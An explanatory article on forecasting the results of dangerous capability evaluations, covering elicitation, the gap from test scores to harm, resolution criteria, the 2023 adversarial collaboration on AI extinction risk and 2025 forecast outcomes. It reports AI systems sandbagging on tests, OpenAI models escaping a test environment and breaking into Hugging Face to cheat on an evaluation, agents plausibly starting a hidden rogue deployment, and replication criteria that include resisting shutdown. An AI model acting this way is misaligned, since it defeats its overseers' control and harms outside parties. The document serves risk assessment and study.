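# Dangerous capability evaluations as forecasting targets, and what their results say about real-world risk

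## What dangerous capability evaluations are and why people forecast their results

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computers, guiding laboratory work on viruses or carrying out AI research on its own. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests on new models before release. Because the results come as dated numbers, people have begun to forecast them. They hope that good forecasts of what AI systems will soon be able to do will give some warning of harms that nobody can yet observe.

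According to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), new general-purpose models often show abilities that their developers did not foresee, so a company could train a model with skills in deception, hacking or weapons design without meaning to. The company therefore has to test for these skills by giving the model tasks and seeing what it can do.

### Forms of evaluation

Evaluators can seldom directly test for the abilities they fear. They can't ethically check, for example, whether an amateur with a chatbot could build a biological weapon. They instead measure performance on proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper to run and should correlate with the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the bioweapon example, with a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen as the proxy.

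The easiest kind of evaluation to run is a set of questions with known answers. LAB-Bench, for instance, covers skills that biologists use, such as designing a laboratory protocol or reasoning about tables and figures. Evaluators can run each new model through a question set quickly, though open-ended questions need a human expert to grade the replies. A model that answers questions about a task correctly may still not be able to do the task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, adds that models can sometimes reach the right option on multiple-choice questions by a shortcut, in which case the score overstates what they know.

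Agent tasks come closer to real work. The model gets tools, such as a command line and the ability to run programs, and must pursue a goal over many steps. Cybench, for example, tests computer security skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded tests of this kind, notes that the hardest Cybench exercises take people days.

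The most direct evidence comes from trials in which researchers give one group of people an AI system, give another group only the ordinary alternatives, and compare how both do on the same difficult task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes one such trial. Non-experts tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus, some with a leading AI model and some with the internet alone. These trials measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other resources available. The comparison group is as important as the AI group because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, however accurate its answers are.

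All of these tests produce scores. Forecasters often choose a milestone in advance, which is a stated level of performance on an evaluation, such as matching a team of experts or solving nine tasks in ten.

Any score also depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the best a model can do through prompts, tools, further training and computing time. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When a research effort called Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and procedures, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's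 abilities but never an upper one, since a model that fails might succeed with better elicitation.

### From a test score to harm

A capability is something a system can do, while a risk combines the chance that harm follows with how bad the harm would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk." *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, points out that harm also depends on where people deploy the model, what the user intends and what filters sit between the model and the user. Risk can therefore change while capability stays the same. It rises if a company removes a safeguard from its model, and it falls if a software maker repairs a flaw that the model can exploit.

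To get from a test result to a statement about harm, an analyst has to argue along a chain:

test score → general ability → help to a real actor → successful attack → damage

The inference gap is the distance between what the evaluation measures and the conclusion about the real world. Each arrow widens the gap because it rests on assumptions that the evaluation did not test.

If a model solves 80% of the exercises on a hacking test, treating that score as a measure of general ability assumes that the exercises resemble real targets. Barnett and Thiergart observe that the score supports a statistical prediction about further exercises from the same set, but that real-world tasks do not come from a standard set. Treating the score this way also assumes that the model did not see the answers during training, since having seen them would make the score too high, and that elicitation was thorough,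 since otherwise the score would be too low. The score can also be too low if the model performs worse under evaluation than in other settings, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging and have sometimes seen in experiments.

A model's dangerous ability becomes **help to a real actor** only if someone who wants to do harm can get access to it. Access is a large assumption. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or reserve it for vetted customers, but an attacker can look for wording that gets around the refusals, steal the model, or use another one that anyone may download. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one of the attempts to quantify the whole chain, assumes that attackers have the access they need and suggests that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that they do. Intent is a separate assumption,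 since most people who could do harm with a tool never try. (The actor may also be the AI system itself, in which case its behaviour takes the place of a person's intent.) The model must also provide something the actor lacks. CSIS pictures each actor on a ladder, with some rungs of money, expertise, equipment and personnel already in place. A state weapons programme may need only one more rung, while a novice may lack nearly all of them, so the same model can differ greatly in how much it helps each.

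A successful biological or nuclear attack requires things a model cannot supply, including physical materials, facilities and practical skill. Someone who learns from a model how to enrich uranium still needs centrifuges. Hacking has far fewer such obstacles because the whole operation can happen online. The main obstacle is defence, and defenders also use AI systems to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. A forecast that assumes defences will stay at today's level will therefore overstate the danger if defenders keep up and understate it if they fall behind.

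**Damage**, finally, depends on the target and the response. A break-in at a server that holds nothing of value does little damage. An outbreak that public health authorities detect in its first week usually does less damage than one they detect in its third month. After an intrusion in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, a response time that an attacker's test score would not have predicted.

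### Why forecast the score and not the catastrophe

Some researchers have asked people to forecast harm directly, which avoids the many assumptions needed to infer harm from an evaluation score. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked specialists and experienced forecasters for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 people with AI as a proximate cause. The question is precise, but it is nearly useless for finding out who forecasts well, because the forecasts can't be scored until 2100 unless extinction happens first, in which case hardly anyone would be left to learn from the result.

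Smaller catastrophes pose the same problem to a lesser degree, because they are rare. Suppose one person puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. This tenfold difference ought to matter a great deal to a government. But the first forecast implies about a 90% chance of ten years without an attack, and the second about 99%, so a decade without one would barely help show which forecast was better. An attack would be stronger evidence, but it is the event everyone wants to prevent.

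Forecasters cannot easily explain away a wrong forecast of an evaluation result, because it specifies a score and a date, such as a score above 60% on a named test by the end of the year. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how experts in ordinary policy debates avoid being proved wrong. They say that something "might happen", which readers may take to mean anything from 10% to 90%, and afterwards they say that it almost happened or that it still will.

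The results also arrive soon and often. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 70% should be wrong three times in ten, and it takes many questions to tell whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%. Developers release new models every few months and evaluators run many tests on them, so a forecaster can build a record within a few years. Forecasts can also help where testing is slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large trials with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time newer models are out. It proposes using data from older models to forecast the uplift from new ones, with cheaper tests as leading indicators.

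A third reason is that a dangerous ability should show up in a test before anyone uses it to do damage, which leaves time to prepare. This reason matters most for safety, but it is also the least certain. Barnett and Thiergart object that the easier abilities meant to serve as warning signs might appear at the same time as the dangerous one, or so shortly before it that the next scheduled test comes too late. Harm can even happen during a test. The Hugging Face intrusion came from OpenAI models that were undergoing a hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

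People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still accept the same test result. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's view on a larger question, and the most useful cruxes would change the views of both sides in a dispute. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes a procedure for generating such questions, describes the ideal case as one where two forecasters who disagree about a distant outcome are more likely to agree once the nearer question is answered. Open Philanthropy explains the similar appeal, in policy, of "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to take certain precautions if its models reach a certain ability. Someone who expects that to happen next year and someone who expects it never to happen can both sign, since the precautions are required only if it happens.

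Finally, companies and governments already act on these results, so forecasting a result partly means forecasting what they will do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Many developers now have written policies that tie precautions to test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that sets an "alert threshold" for its early-warning tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a risk profile from the US standards agency NIST both treat evaluations as a main way of examining a model, and a few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of company practice into law. Government planners could also use forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario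 Analysis* (2026) recommends that agencies tie their contingency plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks without help.

A given result may still reveal little about the risk of catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure how informative various nearer-term questions would be, using a quantity called value of information. This is how much a forecaster expects to change their mind about the risk of catastrophe after learning the answer to a nearer-term question. A question scores high only if its outcome is uncertain and would change the forecaster's mind substantially. The researchers turned interviews with 24 people into 75 questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Even so, the highest-rated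 question would have removed only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, and it concerned a harm, AI causing deaths on a large scale, rather than a capability. Generalist forecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harms, whereas AI specialists gave more weight to questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had made AI systems reliably follow human intentions. These figures are rough because only eight forecasters answered most of the questions, but they suggest that a sceptic may accept a test result as true and still not change their mind much about the risk.

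### How a forecast question works

A forecasting target is a future event or number that people have defined precisely enough to score a prediction about it later. Most of the labour lies in the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event happened. Here is an invented question about an invented hacking test:

> Will an AI system solve at least 90% of the tasks on HarborTest before January 1, 2028?
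>
> *Resolution criteria:* The question resolves Yes if, before that date, the organisation that maintains HarborTest publishes a score of 90% or higher for any AI system available to the public, with one attempt per task and no human help. Otherwise it resolves No.

The details follow the kind of advice forecasting websites give their users. For example, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates instead of phrases like "in this century", a clear authority to decide the outcome, and a headline that matches the criteria below it.

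Vague terms can spoil a forecasting question. Suppose the criteria ask only for a score of 90% or higher before the deadline, without specifying whose measurement counts or how many attempts the system gets at each task. In late 2027, a company announces 93% with ten attempts per task, while the evaluation's maintainers measure 78% with one. Forecasters would disagree about whether the event happened, and both sides would have a case. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a similar problem with a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat at under $100 a dish. The parties had to appoint an arbiter to settle it because it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something.

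A clearly worded question can also miss what people wanted to know. If the criteria accept any score of 90%, and a model reaches it because solutions posted online ended up in its training data, the question resolves Yes although hacking ability has not changed. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasters, lists such "spurious resolutions" among the common failures. Conversely, if the maintainers lose their funding in 2026 and stop publishing, the question resolves No, however good the models have become. Writers who care about the ability itself should name a fallback source and exclude scores that depend on leaked answers, but if they add an exception for every possibility, few forecasters will read the criteria to the end.

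To connect test results with harm, researchers often ask for a conditional forecast, which is a probability that assumes some other event has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that an AI system passes the HarborTest milestone. She puts the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack in 2028 at 8% if it passes and 4% if it does not. Her overall forecast for the attack should be the weighted average, 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 4% = 5%. If she had earlier said 10%, she would have to change at least one of her numbers. Her estimate is twice as high if the system passes as if it does not, but she thinks an attack is unlikely in both cases.

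Two events in a conditional forecast can be linked even if the first does not cause the second, as McCaslin and colleagues made explicit for their own questions. Reaching the milestone might make an attack more likely because criminals would gain a better tool, or it might be a sign that AI is advancing quickly in general. It could also frighten companies into fixing their systems, which would lower the risk. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the *Conditional Trees* study raised this last possibility. The specialists in the study had judged extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems first caused a serious but limited disruption of people's lives, and the reader asked whether such a warning might instead lead the world to take more care. The researchers replied that only four to six people had forecast each such event, and that those people may not have expected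 this kind of warning to provoke much response.

Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 70%:

- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. Because errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an outcome is 70% likely expects an average score of 0.21 if she says 70%. If she says 90% instead, she expects 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50%.

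A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, as measured by scores of this kind. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2013. Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters together in elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues found that these forecasters did not slip back towards the average, as some experts had expected, which is good evidence that their results came from skill rather than luck. But they showed that skill on questions about matters such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe, and they may not be as good at predicting what an AI system will score on a test that nobody has yet run.

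## A 2023 dispute over AI catastrophe and the test result both sides picked

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their forecasts barely changed. Critics suspected that the groups had not argued for long enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard the best case for concern.

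The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

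Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Participants also met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

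| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. In a closing survey, each side could summarise the other's main arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate well either.

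One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary criticised the definition of catastrophe. He argued that AI systems could take control of the world while the economy grew and many people survived, and that the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected. The organisers replied that they had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group, so a milder definition narrowed the gap in relative terms, but most of it remained.

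A participant in the same discussion also pointed out that the organisers had picked the sceptics for their low forecasts, so failing to persuade them is weaker evidence against the case for concern than failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters would be. One of the two specialists in the sceptical group answered that the result was still some evidence, since long debate could have exposed flaws in the sceptics' early thinking and led them to raise their forecasts.

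### Measuring what a question is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers used those two numbers and the participant's original forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

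They scored each question in two ways. The first score is **value of information**, the expected change of mind that McCaslin and colleagues also measured. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the formula is:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *p* lies from an old one *q*:

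D[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because many forecasts were tiny, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%.

The raw scores mean little by themselves, so the researchers compared them with the score of a perfect oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. They took each participant's own best question and found that its median value was 5.29% of the oracle's in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. To show what such values look like, they gave two illustrative forecasters:

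| | Forecast now | Chance of the crux | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

Like the HarborTest forecasts earlier, each pair averages back to the starting forecast, apart from rounding:

- Concerned: 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25.0%
- Sceptic: 0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% = 0.674% + 0.328% = 1.002%

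Someone who expected the answer to raise their forecast on average should already have raised it.

The concerned forecaster's crux is good news that would cut their forecast of the risk by three quarters. The question is still worth only 5% of an oracle, because there is an 80% chance that the good news never comes. In that case, the forecast would rise by less than five points and the forecaster would still be very unsure. The sceptic's crux is a different event, bad news that would more than triple their forecast.

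The most valuable question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named researchers, who work on making AI systems follow human intentions, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The most valuable question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. Both groups cared most about whether people like themselves would change their minds, presumably because that would suggest new evidence they would also find convincing.

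The second score, **value of discrimination**, compares two people and measures how much closer together they should expect to be once they know the answer:

VOD = gap now − [w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C]

The gap is again logarithmic. It is the divergence of the first person's forecast from the second's plus the divergence in the other direction. For the weight *w*, the researchers combined the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means the pair should end up closer, and a negative score means further apart. The question about the five researchers had the most negative score. Those five probably won't halve their estimates, and if they don't, the concerned participants would become somewhat more worried while most sceptics would stay where they were.

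### What a finding by METR would mean to each side

The question that did most to bring the groups' views closer was about a dangerous capability evaluation. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Autonomous replication means an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help.

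Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. Participants answered a ten-minute and an hour-long version of this question, and for 49 pairs, one of the two versions would reduce disagreement more than any other question. The runner-up, about an AI system writing and releasing better AI software without permission, ranked first for only seven pairs.

The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments about AI but said a real demonstration would affect them. If METR reported these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, though an appendix to the study gives a smaller rise, to 0.25%. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Kim, would go from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that a single mistake or malicious person could then release a self-copying AI that nobody could track down. Another, James, was unimpressed. He pointed out that the models might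 only barely pass, that nothing in the question required them to harm anyone, and that a positive result would prompt people to improve their safeguards.

The concerned participants disagreed about what a positive result would mean. Five would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points, in at least one case because dangerous AI would then seem closer. Others found it partly reassuring that evaluators had caught the abilities in time. Ume would lower a 60% forecast to 3%, reasoning that a capable system with hostile aims would hide such abilities, so a system that displayed them openly would most likely be safe. These opposite reactions roughly cancelled out, and the group's median would stay at 25%.

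A negative result would mean that years of progress had passed without these abilities appearing. The median concerned participant's forecast would then fall to 22.78%, and the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The median probability of a positive result was 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried after a negative result.

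These numbers are shaky because each group had only 11 people, and a few different recruits could have changed the rankings of many questions. The answers also seemed to depend on how long people spent on them. The concerned group's median probability of a positive METR result was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long one, although the wording was nearly the same.

### Why the gap hardly closes

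Rosenberg and colleagues work through the METR question for one pair near the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of a positive result | Catastrophe, forecast now | If positive | If negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

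Using a compromise probability of 22.17% for a positive result, the researchers expected the study's best shared crux to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, a reduction of 5.35%. (The 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure. A plain weighted average of the last two gaps in the table gives about 21.7 points.) A positive result would widen the gap between this pair.

Even that one point depends on whose probabilities are right. Weighting by Yael's 31.5% gives an expected gap of 22.7 points, the same as now, while weighting by Blake's 15% gives 20.9. Neither expects their own forecast to move on average, for the same reason that the conditional forecasts above had to average back to the starting forecast. The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake thinks the reassuring result is more likely than Yael does.

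The result is still informative, particularly for Yael, whose estimate would end up at either 30.5% or 19.4%. But both figures are about a hundred times higher than any estimate Blake would give.

A low forecast also limits how much a forecaster can expect to raise it. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise that forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptic may be quite willing to change their mind and still think it unlikely that they will have to.

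The larger reason is that the two groups mostly disagreed about what happens after AI becomes powerful. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Sceptics expected physical abilities to lag behind mental ones, society to react to early signs of danger, and killing everyone to remain very hard. A finding that a model can copy itself would be little evidence about any of these, because it concerns the model's abilities and the dispute is largely about the later steps between ability and harm.

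### What counts as autonomous replication

The hour-long version of the question came with detailed resolution criteria. It resolves Yes if credible evidence shows, by December 31, 2030, that METR or a project with similar goals has established that leading models can do three things:

1. draw up detailed plans for duplicating themselves that they could carry out without direct human intervention;
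2. obtain for themselves the physical, digital or other resources they need to operate and replicate;
3. resist attempts to shut them down while they are running outside a controlled environment.

The models have to show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. The project that runs the tests sets its own standard for what counts as effective. If several projects disagree, a panel of experts determines the majority view. Researchers at Open Philanthropy or a similar group decide which projects count.

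The three criteria differ greatly in difficulty. The first requires only a good plan, whereas the third requires a model to hold out against people trying to stop it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the third ambiguous and described two readings. On the easy reading, a model rents space from several cloud companies and starts new copies whenever someone deletes one. On the hard reading, it breaks into secure private computing clusters and runs there. The reader thought the hard version would take a team of human engineers for the largest models, which need specialised hardware. A forecaster could reasonably give the two readings very different probabilities.

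Participants had also noticed the problem. Wesley, from the concerned group, wrote that the forecast depended heavily on what counted as resisting shutdown. Ash, a sceptic, could imagine models meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way". Blake expected evaluators to pressure a model into the behaviour under artificial conditions, and would have given a far lower probability to a model doing this unprompted in the real world.

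This ambiguity also makes the conditional forecasts harder to interpret. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a positive result as a model fighting off a government, while a sceptic pictures a technical pass in a laboratory. Their forecasts would then differ even if both would react the same way to the same event.

The choice of judge is also a problem. Eve, another sceptic, suspected that safety organisations have an incentive to announce that a model has passed. Ume worried instead that nobody would think it wise to run such a test on a system capable of passing it.

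### The evidence by late 2026

The published evidence comes closest to the first two criteria. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built RepliBench, which divides replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, did best of the five models tested. Given ten attempts per task, it scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest versions in nine. Models could start up copies on rented cloud computers and steal model files that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the five models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

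A perfect score on RepliBench would not settle the forecast question. UK AISI tested the components separately, with simulated versions of some outside services, and does not claim that passing every part means a model could carry out the whole sequence. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't do some of the necessary steps probably can't replicate.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has since examined a related danger from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main conclusion, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) repeats, is that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge. This is a striking conclusion from the judge named in the question, but METR found it only plausible, and running unnoticed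 inside a company would not show that agents could survive outside it.

METR's evidence on the third criterion pointed to No, at least in early 2026. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's judgement that the agents of February and March could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did get out of a controlled environment, which the criterion presupposes, but that doesn't show they could resist a determined effort to shut them down. None of these findings meets all three conditions, and the question stays open for four more years.

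The question may also resolve without a proper test. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of METR's work on this threat, METR has made it a low priority to set a specific evaluation threshold for the threat and is concentrating on more general autonomous abilities. If other groups do the same, the question could resolve No because nobody has reached a conclusion. The concerned participants said in 2023 that a No would make them less worried, but they were imagining that evaluators would have looked for these abilities for years without finding them.

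## Predicting test scores and company risk ratings for 2025

The question that both sides picked in 2023 stays open until the end of 2030, but some other forecasts about AI can already be checked. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey about the end of 2025. They asked what AI systems would score on five tests, how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models, how much money AI companies would make and how worried Americans would be. The survey had 421 respondents, who could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

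Most of the forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the results. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would probably do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The forecasters resembled the concerned group of the 2023 dispute much more than the sceptics, so one might have expected them to overestimate progress.

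### Scores, revenue and public concern

Cybench is the clearest example of a dangerous capability evaluation among the five tests. It consists of 40 capture-the-flag exercises from four professional hacking competitions. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest exercise and almost 25 hours on the hardest. The survey counted only scores from runs in which the model received no guidance on intermediate steps.

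RE-Bench tests AI research skills, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems for models to fix. OSWorld covers simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Question | Level given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
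| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI first judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close, based on an outcome of 66.3%, but has since corrected the outcome to 72.6%, which makes the forecast a second clear underestimate. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents had forecast results for a somewhat different test. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast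 level.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the actual result partly by luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of about 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast from people who had answered before the announcement, with a year still to go. People who answered afterwards forecast somewhat too high, and the two errors offset each other.

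A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some said the exercises were hard but did not work out where the recent trend would lead. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, but the companies published them. The organisers had also listed 35% as the best score so far, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, so anyone who added a year's expected progress to the listed figure started ten points too low. In February 2025, respondents to the same questions in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* came closer, with forecasts of 70.3% on Cybench and 70.8% on OSWorld. However, only eight people answered the Cybench question and ten the OSWorld question, and they had seen more of the evidence.

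An outdated baseline also explains part of the revenue error. The $4.7 billion baseline relied on an August figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct baseline would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Respondents were therefore overconfident on the two questions where progress most exceeded the median forecast. This is weak evidence about their calibration in general, because all 130 ranges for Cybench were checked against the same result.

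### When the target is a company's own rating

The survey's other four questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In the original version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. For each area, respondents gave the probability that by the end of 2025 OpenAI would report a model rated one level higher than its current best, before counting any safeguards.

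| Risk area | Rating needed | Median probability | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium or above | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium or above | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High or above | 30% | Yes, on a contestable reading |
| Persuasion | High or above | 40% | None |

Anyone with access to a model can run Cybench and count the solved exercises, but a risk rating exists only if OpenAI issues one. Forecasting a rating therefore requires predicting what the model will be able to do, how OpenAI will interpret the evidence, and whether the category will still exist by the deadline. OpenAI also has an interest in a low rating, because its original framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. Some respondents expected this kind of pressure to keep the ratings down.

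A company's risk ratings depend in large part on its own judgement. Under OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), test results inform the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold, but the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and can ask for further research before it decides. Forecasters who agree on all of a model's future test scores could therefore still disagree about its rating.

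OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, with more than eight months left on the questions. It dropped the low and medium risk levels, which it said had played no operational role. It also split model autonomy into three parts and made only one of them, AI self-improvement, a fully tracked category. Nuclear and radiological dangers moved to a list of areas for further research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with it through rules on political use and investigations of misuse.

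Two of the four questions had resolved before OpenAI revised its framework. The company had rated its Deep Research agent medium in cybersecurity and o3-mini medium in autonomy. The revision removed the medium rating, so if it had come a few months earlier, OpenAI could not have reported either result. The persuasion question never resolved.

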